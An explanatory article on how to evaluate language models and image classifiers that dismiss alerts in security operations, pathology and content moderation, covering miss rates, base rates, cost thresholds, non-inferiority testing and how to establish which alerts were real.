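# Validating language models that dismiss alerts in security, pathology and content moderation

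## What it means for a model to dismiss an alert

Hospitals, companies and online platforms use systems that flag items for a person to review, such as a tissue sample that may contain cancer, a login that may be a break-in, or a post that may break the rules. Each flagged item is an alert. Triage is the first decision about an alert, which is either to escalate it to a person for review or to dismiss it, closing it without anyone looking at it.

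People used to do most of this work, with some help from fixed rules and older kinds of machine learning. Organisations increasingly use large language models for it. These are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can read an alert, look up related records and write a conclusion. If the model escalates a harmless alert, somebody spends a few minutes checking it and finds the mistake. If it dismisses a real case (an alert that reflects an attack, a cancer or a dangerous post), that is a miss, and normally nobody finds out.

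### The three settings

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers for intrusions. Detection software applies rules to records of logins, network traffic and running programs, and raises an alert whenever a rule matches. Engineers write many of these rules broadly to avoid missing attacks, so many of the alerts are noise. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that one centre collected between 2018 and 2022. In 49% of them, the rule had correctly matched suspicious activity that turned out to have a business reason. Another 27% came from attacks that failed, and only 0.01% came from attacks that succeeded.

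First-tier analysts, often the most junior people in the centre, read these alerts and either close them or pass them to more experienced colleagues. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a closed alert may get no further review, so a dismissed attack carries on. The breach of the American retailer Target is the usual example, and *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a case where critical signals got lost among false ones.

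In a pathology laboratory the alert is usually a slide. The tissue comes from a patient whose doctor suspects disease or who was called in for screening. Laboratory staff cut it into thin slices, stain them and mount them on glass. A consultant pathologist then reads the slides, under a microscope or on a screen, and writes a report. A miss is a cancer reported as benign. The patient is reassured, and the disease may grow for months or years before symptoms bring them back. Most evidence on automated screening in pathology comes from image classifiers, which give each image a score, and not from language models.

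A platform's moderation queue holds posts that users have reported or automated filters have flagged. Contractors do much of the reading. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the firms whose staff review posts for Facebook and Instagram. The harm from a miss varies more here than in the other two settings. Often an insult or a nude picture stays up, but the most serious misses can involve child sexual exploitation. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), its platforms sent over 2.6 million reports of such exploitation to the US clearing house for these cases in the last quarter of 2025, some of them about a child in apparent imminent danger.

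### How a language model triages an alert

Microsoft documents the whole sequence for the triage agent in its Defender security product, part of which is still in preview. One of the alert types the agent covers is a password spray, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords against many accounts.

When an alert is created, the agent starts and assigns the alert to itself. The model receives the alert as text that gives the name of the rule, the time, and the accounts and machines involved. This is rarely enough to decide anything, so the model gathers context. Because it cannot see the network directly, it writes a search request, and ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model then either requests another search or moves on. For a password spray, it might look up whether any of the logins succeeded and whether the address they came from belongs to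 the company. The system that Wei and colleagues built made about three such lookups per alert and took a median of two and a half minutes.

The agent then gives a verdict with a written reason. If it judges the alert a false alarm, Microsoft's software classifies the alert as a false positive and resolves it. If it judges the threat real, the incident stays open for an analyst. The same agent handles emails that employees report as phishing, and Microsoft's *Phishing Triage Agent* states that a language model makes that judgement too.

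Moderation needs less searching, because much of the evidence is in the post. The model compares the post with the platform's written rules and returns a verdict. An image classifier in pathology is simpler still. It scores the slide, and software compares the score with a threshold.

In all of these systems the model only produces an output and other software closes the alert, so designers can put rules between the two. Wei and colleagues route each alert through one or more specialised checks and cautiously treat the whole alert as needing action if any single check flags it. But their categories that need no action include "undetermined", for alerts with insufficient evidence, which another designer might well have sent to a person. The model's written reason is a limited safeguard, because an analyst can check it when an alert is escalated but normally nobody reads it when an alert is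 dismissed.

### Four levels of authority

Organisations can give the same model very different amounts of power. It can rank the queue, so that people read the most worrying alerts first. It can advise a reader, who sees the verdict and makes the decision. It can dismiss within limits, closing some kinds of alert and leaving the rest to people. Or it can dismiss freely, closing any kind of alert. Only the last two arrangements are designed to close alerts that no person has read.

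Ranking alerts can unintentionally leave some of them unread, though. If a team gets through only the top third of its queue each day, a low rank amounts to a dismissal, even if the organisation doesn't call it one. When a model only advises, people may still miss problems, because they tend to overlook what they seldom see and may check less carefully after seeing the model's assessment.

Microsoft's agent triages, and so can dismiss, only the alert types on a published list (reported emails, several dozen cloud warnings and three kinds of identity alert), and the customer chooses among them. Meta's limit is based on confidence instead. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that language models were taking posts out of review queues in certain circumstances, when the company was "highly confident" that the posts broke no rules. Outsiders can easily inspect a limit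 based on alert type, whereas a limit based on confidence is only as reliable as the confidence estimate.

Language models are still rarely allowed to dismiss alerts without human review, at least in security. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, coded 892 Reddit posts by security practitioners and found that most described language models as decision support, fewer used them for triage with a human check, and very few gave them full control. The posts end in September 2025 and come from people who chose to discuss the subject online. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, reports similar results from a more recent survey for Prophet Security, which sells such tools. In that survey, 57% of respondents required a human to review every verdict before closure, and none granted full autonomy. The other 43% did not report such a rule, so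 some alerts are probably already being closed without review. This may be happening without a set process, since Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

### Why organisations want it

Teams receive more alerts than they can read. The figures usually quoted for this in security need care because most come from surveys that a vendor ran or paid for, and a large backlog helps sell the vendor's product. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed practitioners for the AI company Crogl, and CIO Dive and TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) both covered the results. The analyst firm Omdia surveyed security staff for Microsoft, which published the findings in *Unify now or pay later* (2026). Techzine reported a survey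 by Vectra AI, and *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reported one by Dropzone AI.

| Vendor behind the survey | People asked | Alerts per day | Share not investigated | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crogl | 649 | 4,330 on average | 63% | CIO Dive |
| Microsoft | 300 | – | 42% | Microsoft |
| Vectra AI | 1,450 | 2,992 | 63% | Techzine |
| Prophet Security | 250 | median about 100, mean near 1,000 | 28% | Kohgadai |
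| Dropzone AI | – | – | 55% | Kelly |

The spread is wide, partly because daily volumes differ by orders of magnitude between centres and no standard benchmark exists, according to *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in security. The one centre that Yang and colleagues measured directly received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, far above any survey average.

Some of the numbers also seem inconsistent. In the Crogl survey, according to TechSpective, seven people on average manage 4,330 daily alerts and investigate 37% of them, or about 1,600. Even if all seven did nothing else for eight hours, they would have roughly two minutes per investigated alert. Analysts in the user study for *SherAgent* (2026), a research system for tracing attacks, needed 10 to 20 minutes for one high-severity alert. Either most of the 1,600 get only a glance, or the averages do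 not describe any actual team. The shortage of analysts is still hard to doubt. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take nearly 94 full-time analysts working without breaks.

The best argument for letting a model dismiss alerts is that teams already leave many unopened. An unopened alert is in effect dismissed without a look at the evidence, so a model that misses some attacks might still catch more than a team that reads four alerts in ten. The advantage may be smaller than it appears, because teams tend to open the severe alerts first, and the unread ones probably include fewer real cases than their number suggests. Still, 60% of respondents in Kohgadai's survey said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material.

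The argument does not carry over to pathology, where doctors read the slides late but do read them. In the United Kingdom, IBMS (2026), the professional body for biomedical scientists, reports that fewer than 10% of providers meet the 7- or 10-day targets for reporting tissue samples. The government wants 98% of these tests reported within 10 days by March 2029, which the Royal College of Pathologists calls ambitious given the number of vacancies and planned retirements. A model that dismissed some slides would free consultants to read the rest, but it would replace a trained doctor's reading, which is much harder to outperform than leaving an alert unopened.

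Moderation lies somewhere in between. By Meta's count, users post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram each quarter, so people could never see more than a small fraction. But posts in the review queue were there for a person to read. Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that language models have already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, and that AI should handle nine in ten for certain content types by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that the change should save billions a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and says its models make 13% fewer errors than people while catching 10% more violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises a Guardian report in which employees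 described "skeleton teams" and systems that miss nuance, especially outside English. Catching 10% more violations than human reviewers is an improvement, but the figure doesn't show how many violations both miss.

### Measuring misses

Suppose 10,000 alerts arrive and 10 of them are real. A model dismisses 90% of the benign ones and 2 of the real ones.

| | Escalated | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
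| Real cases | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Benign alerts | 999 | 8,991 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,007 | 8,993 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all alerts that are real cases, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The miss rate is the share of real cases that the model dismisses, 2 out of 10, or 20%. Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the model does not dismiss, 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false omission rate is the share of dismissed alerts that are real cases, 2 out of 8,993, or about 0.02%.

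So the model's dismissals are right 99.98% of the time, but if each real alert is a separate attack, it misses one attack in five. A vendor could truthfully report either figure. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The model gets 8,999 of the 10,000 alerts right (90%), while a rule that dismissed everything would get 9,990 right (99.9%) and catch no attacks.

The false omission rate looks so good because harmless alerts swamp it. Write *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *d* for the share of benign alerts that the model dismisses. Then

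false omission rate = *mb* / (*mb* + *d*(1 − *b*))

When the base rate *b* is tiny, the share of dismissals that are wrong is also tiny, almost regardless of the miss rate *m*. At the 0.01% base rate that Yang and colleagues measured, the same model's dismissals would be right 99.998% of the time, even though it would still miss 20% of the real cases. The illustrative 20% is not pessimistic, since each of the five common agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed at least 40.4% of attack-related alerts.

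Low base rates also mean that most escalated alerts are harmless. Of the 1,007 escalated alerts, 8 are real, so analysts review about 125 harmless alerts for each attack. The security researcher Stefan Axelsson formalised this problem for intrusion detection long before language models, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, still treats it as a main cause of analysts' fatigue. The problem puts steady pressure on any team to let the model dismiss more alerts.

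Alerts and attacks do not match one to one. If 0.01% of Yang and colleagues' 115 million alerts belonged to successful attacks, that is around 11,500 alerts, but the centre knew of only 11 successful attacks in the period. A model could dismiss a fifth of those 11,500 alerts and still catch every attack, or keep nearly all of them and miss an attack that set off only one alert. In pathology, one patient's tissue often fills several slides, so slides and patients do not match one to one either.

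## Deciding what the model may dismiss and how many misses are acceptable

An organisation that lets a model close alerts without human review will miss some real cases, so it should write down how many it can accept before testing the model. If it waits for the results, it can too easily keep only the alert types that came out well and describe those as the plan.

### Writing the claim

The claim has to cover which types of alert the model may dismiss, which it must pass to people whatever it concludes, what share it may close and what miss rate is tolerable. For a company that wants help with emails its staff report as phishing, it might read:

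> The model may dismiss reported emails, except those sent to the finance team or to anyone with administrator rights. It may dismiss at most 85% of them in any week. It may miss at most 2% of the attacks that begin with a reported email. An attack counts as missed if the model dismissed every alert the attack raised.

The weekly cap on dismissals is useful even alongside a limit on the miss rate, because people can notice that the model closed 98% of its alerts in one day, but they can't see misses as they happen. US regulators capped AutoPap, an early automated reader of cervical smears, in much the same way.

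The claim is made separately for each alert type because real cases cluster in certain types. Of the 1,247 alerts in the test that Tsegai and colleagues ran, all 187 from one rule about malformed web requests belonged to the attack, and none of the 433 about successful mail logins did. But the simulated attacker mostly scanned a web server, so this result doesn't justify letting the model dismiss every login alert. An intruder with a stolen password shows up as a successful login, and seven of the 11 real attacks that Yang and colleagues traced came in through existing user accounts.

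### The cost rule

Reviewing an alert costs the same whether or not the alert is real. Dismissing it costs nothing if it is benign and a great deal if it is real. Write *r* for the cost of a review, *C* for the cost of a miss and *p* for the probability that the alert is real. The expected cost of dismissing is then *p* × *C*, and dismissal makes sense only if

*p* × *C* < *r*, or *p* < *r* / *C*

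Pauker and Kassirer reasoned the same way about medical treatment. *The threshold model revisited* describes their model, which gives the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not treating.

If a review costs $30 and a miss costs $1 million (round numbers chosen for illustration), dismissing an alert saves money on average only when the probability of a miss is below 30 / 1,000,000, or 0.003%. At those costs, one miss cancels the savings from about 33,333 dismissals.

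A test measures miss rates, so this limit needs converting. For the alerts a model has dismissed, the average of *p* is the false omission rate. Set that equal to the limit *t* = *r* / *C*, keep *b* for the base rate and *d* for the share of benign alerts dismissed, and solve for the miss rate *m*:

*m* = *t* × *d*(1 − *b*) / (*b*(1 − *t*))

With a base rate of 0.1% and 90% of benign alerts dismissed, *m* is about 2.7%. To dismiss 33,333 benign alerts, the model has to process about 37,000 alerts, of which 37 are real, so one miss is a miss rate of 1 in 37, or 2.7%. A good model could plausibly dismiss 90% of benign alerts. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a benchmark for security analysis, Claude 4.5 Sonnet cleared 46 of 50 benign alerts and missed none of 50 real ones, although no live queue has such a high proportion of attacks.

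At a miss rate of 2.7%, the organisation breaks even compared with reviewing everything, so 2.7% is an upper limit and a poor target. At 1%, it would keep just under two thirds of its savings on reviews after the cost of misses.

The false omission rate is also an average, so it can hide a high miss rate for one type of alert. Two misses among 100,000 dismissals give a rate of 0.002%, which is within the limit. But if both misses fell among 1,000 dismissals of one type, the rate for that type is 0.2%, more than sixty times the limit, and people should review those alerts instead. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every real case. If they recognise only 90% of them, a review prevents only 90% of the loss, and the tolerable miss rate rises to about 3.0%.

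In AIDA, the best design that Tsegai and colleagues built, one agent challenges each proposed verdict and another makes the decision. It dismissed nearly 99% of benign alerts and missed 3.1% of attack alerts. At that benign dismissal rate and a 0.1% base rate, the ceiling on misses is just under 3.0%, so AIDA narrowly fails. In the test, 99.3% of its dismissals were benign. The other 0.7% were real attacks, which is over 200 times the limit, but 18% of the test alerts were real. Both percentages have to be converted to a live queue's base rate before they can be compared with the limit.

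### How far the assumed costs move the answer

All the rows below assume that the model dismisses 90% of benign alerts.

| Cost of a review | Cost of a miss | Base rate | Highest probability | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $1 million | 0.1% | 0.003% | 2.7% |
| $30 | $10 million | 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.27% |
| $30 | $100,000 | 0.1% | 0.03% | 27% |
| $5 | $1 million | 0.1% | 0.0005% | 0.45% |
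| $30 | $1 million | 1% | 0.003% | 0.27% |
| $30 | $1 million | 0.01% | 0.003% | 27% |

A tenfold change in the assumed cost of a miss changes the answer tenfold, so the choice of that number largely determines the result. In the last row, where real cases are rarest, the model may miss over a quarter of them, because each hour of review prevents less loss when attacks are rare. With a $100,000 miss and a 0.01% base rate, there is no limit on misses, because the average alert is already not worth opening. A team that reaches that conclusion should doubt either its estimate of the loss or the detection rules that raise the alerts.

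The $30 cost of a review is also less reliable than it looks. When a team cannot read its whole queue, opening one alert means leaving another closed, so the cost should be the value of what the analyst would have found in the next alert. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) deals with this by choosing the cut-off that gives the best result within the number of alerts the analysts can review.

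### When a miss has no honest price

A centre like the one Yang and colleagues studied, with 11 successful attacks in four years, has hardly enough attacks to estimate their average cost, and a single very bad breach could cost far more than the rest. About the best it can do is repeat the calculation with a low and a high estimate and check whether the decision changes.

Researchers have used doctors' decisions to infer how much a missed case matters relative to a false alarm. A radiologist who recalls more women for further tests after a mammogram finds more cancers but also alarms more healthy patients. If experienced radiologists already strike the right balance, the point at which they stop recalling women shows how they weigh the two. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers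 mostly at the US Food and Drug Administration, uses an earlier American estimate based on this reasoning. It values finding a cancer 162 times as much as sparing a healthy woman a recall. Fan and colleagues calculated a ratio of 111 for Europe, where two radiologists usually read each mammogram and recall fewer women.

The estimate depends on the statistical model and on how researchers define a true cancer, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, and it ignores differences in patients' risk. It also treats current practice as correct, so a radiologist who recalls extra women for fear of being sued would seem to value finding cancers more highly. Because the estimate reflects the value of avoiding a false recall, not of saving a radiologist's reading time, it cannot directly replace the $30 and $1 million in the cost rule.

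Any cut-off implies how many unnecessary reviews a missed case is worth, even if nobody has chosen that number. A common way to choose a cut-off is Youden's index, which adds sensitivity to specificity (the share of benign cases correctly cleared) and takes the highest total. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, used it for one of two example cut-offs for Mirai, an image classifier, on 864 screening mammograms with cancer and 113,365 without. With those numbers, using the index means treating one more missed cancer as a fair exchange for about 131 more healthy exams that nobody has to read. At $30 a reading, that values a cancer at under $4,000, a figure that presumably no hospital would endorse.

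Bernstein and colleagues recommend neither cut-off, and they object to utility values like 162 because these are hard to define and may be hard to justify economically or ethically. They would leave acceptable limits to a policy decision that involves patients, hospitals and regulators. Such a group can decide whether a drop in the number of cancers found is tolerable without agreeing on a utility value. For example, in the Norwegian data that Fan and colleagues reanalysed, an image classifier that dismissed 70% of patients before any reading would have cut the cancers found from 6.1 to 5.3 per 1,000.

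### Compared with what?

A miss rate is only high or low against something, and the choice can decide the result before any testing starts. Bernstein and colleagues counted the same misses in several ways:

| Cancers, out of 864 | Dismissing 36% of exams | Dismissing 75% of exams |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by the classifier | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, caught by radiologists at the time | 30 | 141 |
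| Net loss if radiologists also find 30% more of the cancers they used to miss in the remaining exams | 0 | 121 |

The top row compares the classifier with perfect performance, without guessing what a person would have done. A patient whose cancer nobody looked for has a fair complaint, even if a tired radiologist might also have missed it. But as a pass mark for everyday alerts, this standard would also rule out the present service.

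The middle row compares the model with the present human reader, which suits pathology and mammography because people there read every case. The comparison needs an accurate estimate of how many cases that reader misses. Clebak, Partin and Hemerly (2024), in *Using Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, put the sensitivity of mammography at 87%, which means 13% of cancers are missed, while *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* reports that specialists miss up to 31% of breast cancers. A vendor free to choose between these figures could use the higher one to justify a model that misses more cancers. The comparator should be the local service as it runs, with two readers if it uses two.

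The bottom row counts a hypothetical 30% improvement in radiologists' detection as a benefit of the classifier. Radiologists might do better with fewer exams to read and a higher proportion of cancers among them. If they found only 10% more, dismissing 36% of exams would lose about 17 cancers.

Security teams have a weaker comparator. At the centre Yang and colleagues studied, fixed rules handled 45% of alerts automatically in the later years, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. Even if all nine had spent eight hours every day only on alerts, they would have had about 19 seconds for each. Comparing a model with careful review of every alert would therefore hold it to a standard the team has never met.

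Suppose a security team opens 40% of its alerts, starting with the severe ones. These contain 70% of the attacks, and analysts recognise 90% of the attacks they open, so the team catches 63%. If a model wrongly dismissed 10% of attacks but left a queue short enough to read in full, the same analysts would catch 81%. These numbers are invented, but a team can estimate its own by reviewing a random sample of the alerts it never opened.

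However, the fewer alerts a team opens, the easier it is for a model to look good by this comparison, and cutting staff after deployment lowers the standard further. The organisation should therefore measure its present performance once, before deployment, and hold the model to that figure. It should also ask what the same money would achieve if spent on better detection rules or another analyst.

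In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, detection fell from 97% to 89% as analysts went from reviewing 12% of flagged alerts to reviewing all of them, because the analysts wrongly cleared some attacks. This result doesn't justify reducing human review of alerts that a model dismisses. The simulation assumes that the system acts on every flagged alert that nobody reviews, whereas no action is taken on a dismissed alert.

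Whichever comparator an organisation picks, it will probably have to accept some loss of sensitivity against it. In the medical case, Fan and colleagues explain that when researchers apply a classifier to old exams that radiologists have already read, dismissing an exam can remove a cancer the radiologist found but cannot add one the radiologist missed. Sensitivity can only stay level or fall, so what remains to be decided is how large a fall is acceptable.

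Before the test, the organisation sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest amount by which the new arrangement may be worse than the comparator and still pass. The new arrangement passes only if the whole confidence interval (the range of differences that the data leave plausible) lies within the margin. If current readers miss 13% of cancers and the margin is two percentage points, the test has to rule out a miss rate above 15%.

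A non-inferiority test is much stricter than a finding of no significant difference, which a small test can produce for almost any system. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports a trial of one image classifier on old exams from several makers' machines. With a single cut-off, the classifier would have found 4.81 cancers per 1,000 exams, not significantly fewer than the two radiologists who normally read each exam. On Philips machines alone, detection fell from 5.73 to 3.99 per 1,000, a loss of nearly a third, but this drop was not statistically significant either. The Philips result would have failed a non-inferiority test with any sensible margin, because the data could not rule out a large loss. The classifier did flag 10 of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed.

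Margins can also add up. If each new model only has to come within two points of the one before it, performance could fall ten points over five updates, so evaluators should compare every version with the original comparator.

### Alerts, incidents and patients

The harm from a miss depends on the attack or patient missed, but software counts alerts. Of the network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 that Yang and colleagues examined, 1,114 came from just three successful attacks, which raised 1,101, 12 and 1 alerts.

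A model that dismissed all 13 alerts from the two quieter attacks would have missed two of the three attacks, yet its miss rate would have been 1.2%, below the 2.7% ceiling. Nearly all the alerts from the largest attack, 1,069 of them, were for repeated attempts to log in to websites, so an alert-level miss rate on this data would mostly measure whether the model recognises that pattern.

A model tends to treat similar alerts similarly, so several alerts from one attack may not give it several independent chances to catch the attack. If a model missed 3.1% of alerts independently, it would miss all three alerts in about one of every 33,000 three-alert attacks. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts in one test, but it dismissed all three alerts about service scanning (an attacker probing which programs a machine runs). Three alerts are too few to conclude much from about scanning, but they are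 a reason not to multiply the probabilities. All 225 attack alerts in that test also came from one four-day campaign, so a count by incident has a sample of one.

For security, the claim should therefore count incidents and set a time limit, because some alerts recur for a long time. *SherAgent* reports a distinct group that recurred for more than seven days, and takes this as a sign that someone had misidentified or badly contained the original break-in. A model that escalates on day eight has arguably missed the attack. The claim covers only attacks that raise alerts, and the network alerts in Yang and colleagues' study could not reveal four of the 11 attacks they traced. In medicine the unit is usually the patient, again within a stated period. Bernstein and colleagues count a cancer if doctors confirm it within 12 months of the mammogram, so their misses exclude cancers confirmed later.

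### Alerts the model may not touch

Some types of alert should go to a person however sure the model is. They include types where the harm from a miss is too grave to put a number on, such as threats to a child's life or alerts on the machines that control every account in a company, and types too new or too rare for anyone to have tested the model on them. In moderation, the law decides part of the list, because platforms have legal duties over material such as child sexual exploitation. Sacra's *Avoiding Incorrect Decisions in SOC Automation* describes how the security chief of a Fortune 500 company divided the work. The model starts with duplicates and obvious noise, and a person still makes the final decision to close an alert. The expected next step is to hand routine noise over to the model while people keep the high-consequence decisions.

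Ordinary software should enforce the list before the model gives any verdict, using a fixed rule that gives the same answer every time. When an alert arrives, the rule checks the detection name, machine and account, and sends reserved alerts straight to the human queue. The model can still gather evidence on those alerts but cannot close them. The rule should use only fields that the organisation's own systems fill in, because an attacker may have written the text of an email or a file name.

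A model's stated confidence is a much weaker gate. In one case from Tsegai and colleagues, an agent reported 0.95 confidence that some routine mail logins were an attack. That error would only have caused an unnecessary review, and a later step corrected it. A dismissal with the same confidence would leave a 5% chance that the alert was real, over 1,600 times the limit in the worked example. To work as a gate, a confidence score would have to reliably distinguish 99.99% from 99.997%, and checking this would take tens of thousands of alerts at each level. AIDA's designers let the final judge see the confidence figures but told it to decide on the evidence.

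Image classifiers' scores are more consistent than a language model's stated confidence, but they still shift with conditions. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, the same cut-off flagged 23.5% of exams from Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from Philips machines. Of the 16 cancers that radiologists found and the classifier missed, 12 were on Philips machines. A hospital that switched from one make to the other would therefore have changed its dismissal rate, even with the same software.

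Fixed rules can also require a minimum of evidence before an alert is dismissed. In Tsegai and colleagues' study, 211 of the 602 misses by the five common agent designs came after their searches had found nothing. Software could block the dismissal of an alert when every search has come back empty. In the same runs, this would have sent people 937 benign alerts. At $30 per review, that is about $130 for every miss prevented. At a base rate of 0.1%, the figure would be nearer $29,000, still far less than the cost of a $1 million miss.

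Fixed rules become outdated, though. In collections of detection rules, the exceptions that engineers add to silence false alarms accumulate and persist (*The Exclusion Ratchet*, 2026). A list of alert types that a model may dismiss could easily grow in the same way, through a series of reasonable requests. Each entry should have an owner and an expiry date, and should be renewed only if new evidence supports it.

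## Establishing which alerts were real

The example claim in the previous section was that a model misses at most 2% of the attacks that begin with a reported email. To check this, the company has to know which reported emails began an attack, including any in the dismissed pool (all the alerts the model has closed).

A test therefore needs a label for each alert, recording whether it was real or benign. Labels can come from several sources, all of which are sometimes wrong. Most of the errors make the model look more accurate than it is, because when it dismisses a real case that nobody recognised, the dismissal counts as correct.

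### Past decisions

Most organisations already hold thousands of labels, because analysts, pathologists and moderators record a decision on every item they close. These labels cost nothing extra and reflect the organisation's own mix of alerts. But a first-tier analyst may have spent two minutes on each alert. If that analyst closed a real attack as benign, a test based on these labels marks a model correct for dismissing the alert and counts a false alarm if the model escalates it. The test measures how often the model agrees with the staff, so it can't detect real problems that both missed.

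*REFINE* (2026), a paper on alert triage, points out that interviews have found security managers and their analysts in disagreement, and that triage criteria also change over time. A team that closed an alert in 2023 might escalate the same alert today.

Errors in the records can also make a model look less accurate than it is. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) had a language model mark which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work. The model flagged about 300 postings incorrectly, according to a field that employers had filled in. After reading the text, Farahat estimated that 86% of these postings did offer remote work and that the employer's field was wrong.

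Rechecking only the items where the model and the record disagree misses any errors they share. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (Aslam, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) used this method to evaluate an image classifier in three Welsh health boards. Pathologists first diagnosed 848 cases without the classifier. Where its result matched the diagnosis, the researchers kept the diagnosis as the answer. Where the two differed, at least two experts, who were not blinded to the classifier's finding, discussed the case. These discussions caught a cancer that a pathologist had signed off as a benign ulcer. But a cancer that both the pathologist and the classifier missed would have been counted as benign. The classifier's reported sensitivity was 100% on 40 cancers, and two such misses would lower it to 95%.

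Labels that people record after a model goes live are weaker still, because the reviewer has often read the model's verdict first. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) found in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* that analysts at a university security centre reused an AI assistant's output in their closing reports in over 90% of cases. The assistant may well have been right in most of them, but anyone who later tests it on those cases is partly comparing it with itself. Labels should be recorded before the model is deployed, or by reviewers who cannot see its verdicts.

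### Panels of experts

Several experts can label the same item independently and let the majority decide. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues gave eight specialists the slides of 792 skin lesions that doctors at German hospitals had suspected were melanoma. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions. They agreed least often on melanomas that had not yet become invasive, with full agreement on only 10 of 73. The panel also overturned 14.9% of the hospitals' original diagnoses, and it judged seven lesions that a hospital had called harmless moles to be invasive melanomas.

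On 72 lesions no diagnosis got five votes, so the most experienced pathologist decided alone. This pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel, and 37 of the 72 lesions were labeled invasive melanoma, out of 199 invasive melanomas in the whole set. Nearly a fifth of the invasive melanoma labels therefore depend on one person's opinion. A classifier that caught every undisputed invasive melanoma but cleared 18 of those 37 would have a miss rate of 9% if the disputed lesions count and zero if they don't. An evaluator should report both figures, because the live queue contains many disputed cases and dropping them makes the test easier than real use. Labels are at least as hard to establish in content moderation, since people often disagree about whether a post is hateful at all.

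A second reader may be a cheaper way to get much of the benefit. At one hospital that required two pathologists to agree on any melanoma, diagnoses differed from the panel's in 5.7% of cases, compared with 17% to 19% at the five other hospitals with enough cases to compare. That hospital also ran extra stains and imaging on doubtful lesions, so the lower rate can't be attributed to the second reader alone.

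The eight specialists made 6,336 readings to label those 792 lesions, about a quarter of which were invasive melanomas. In a security queue where 0.1% of alerts are real, a panel would have to read about 1,000 to find one.

### What happens afterwards

Experts can settle some uncertain cases only after more time has passed. In breast screening, for example, an interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening appointment. Researchers can link screening records to later diagnoses to find patients who were wrongly cleared.

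But some of these cancers were invisible at the time. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the images of 46 interval cancers and judged that the original readers had missed 17% of them. They saw no sign of cancer in 41%, even in hindsight, and the rest had faint or ambiguous signs. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) reviewed 119 interval cancers in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* and classed 31% as potentially missed. Every one of these cancers is a miss for the patient, but only the visible ones count as misses in a comparison with a human reader. Anyone reporting misses has to specify which count they are using, because the two differ here by a factor of three or more.

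Outcomes are also recorded only when somebody looks for them. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 cancers that followed a clear mammogram. Nine were found only because the patients were at high risk and had extra MRI scans. The earliest of the 18 diagnoses came 98 days after the mammogram and the median was 239 days, so a test with only three months of follow-up would have recorded no misses. Records can be incomplete even after long follow-up. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study, allowed up to 39 months and still found interval cancers missing from local databases. The researchers added known cases until each screening service matched its own interval cancer rate in a national system.

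Security teams have no equivalent of the cancer registries and follow-up appointments that can reveal a missed diagnosis in pathology. Ransomware becomes obvious when it locks files, but an intruder who only copies them may never be discovered. The centre that Yang and colleagues studied knew of 11 successful attacks in four years, and the number it missed is unknown. The lack of a known breach is therefore very weak evidence that an alert was benign. When a team does discover a breach, it should trace the earlier alerts from it and correct their labels, because the breach is good evidence that those alerts were real.

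### Planted, simulated and public cases

Testers can avoid searching for hidden real cases by planting cases they know should be flagged, called seeded cases, and counting how many the model dismisses. A seeded case might be a harmless imitation of an attack or a slide from a patient with confirmed cancer. The result applies only to the kinds of case that testers thought to plant, and cases that people have already recognised are probably easier than the ones they overlooked.

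Convincing test cases are also hard to make. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built test cases by deleting single facts from medical notes. When a panel of models checked 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 44% failed, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

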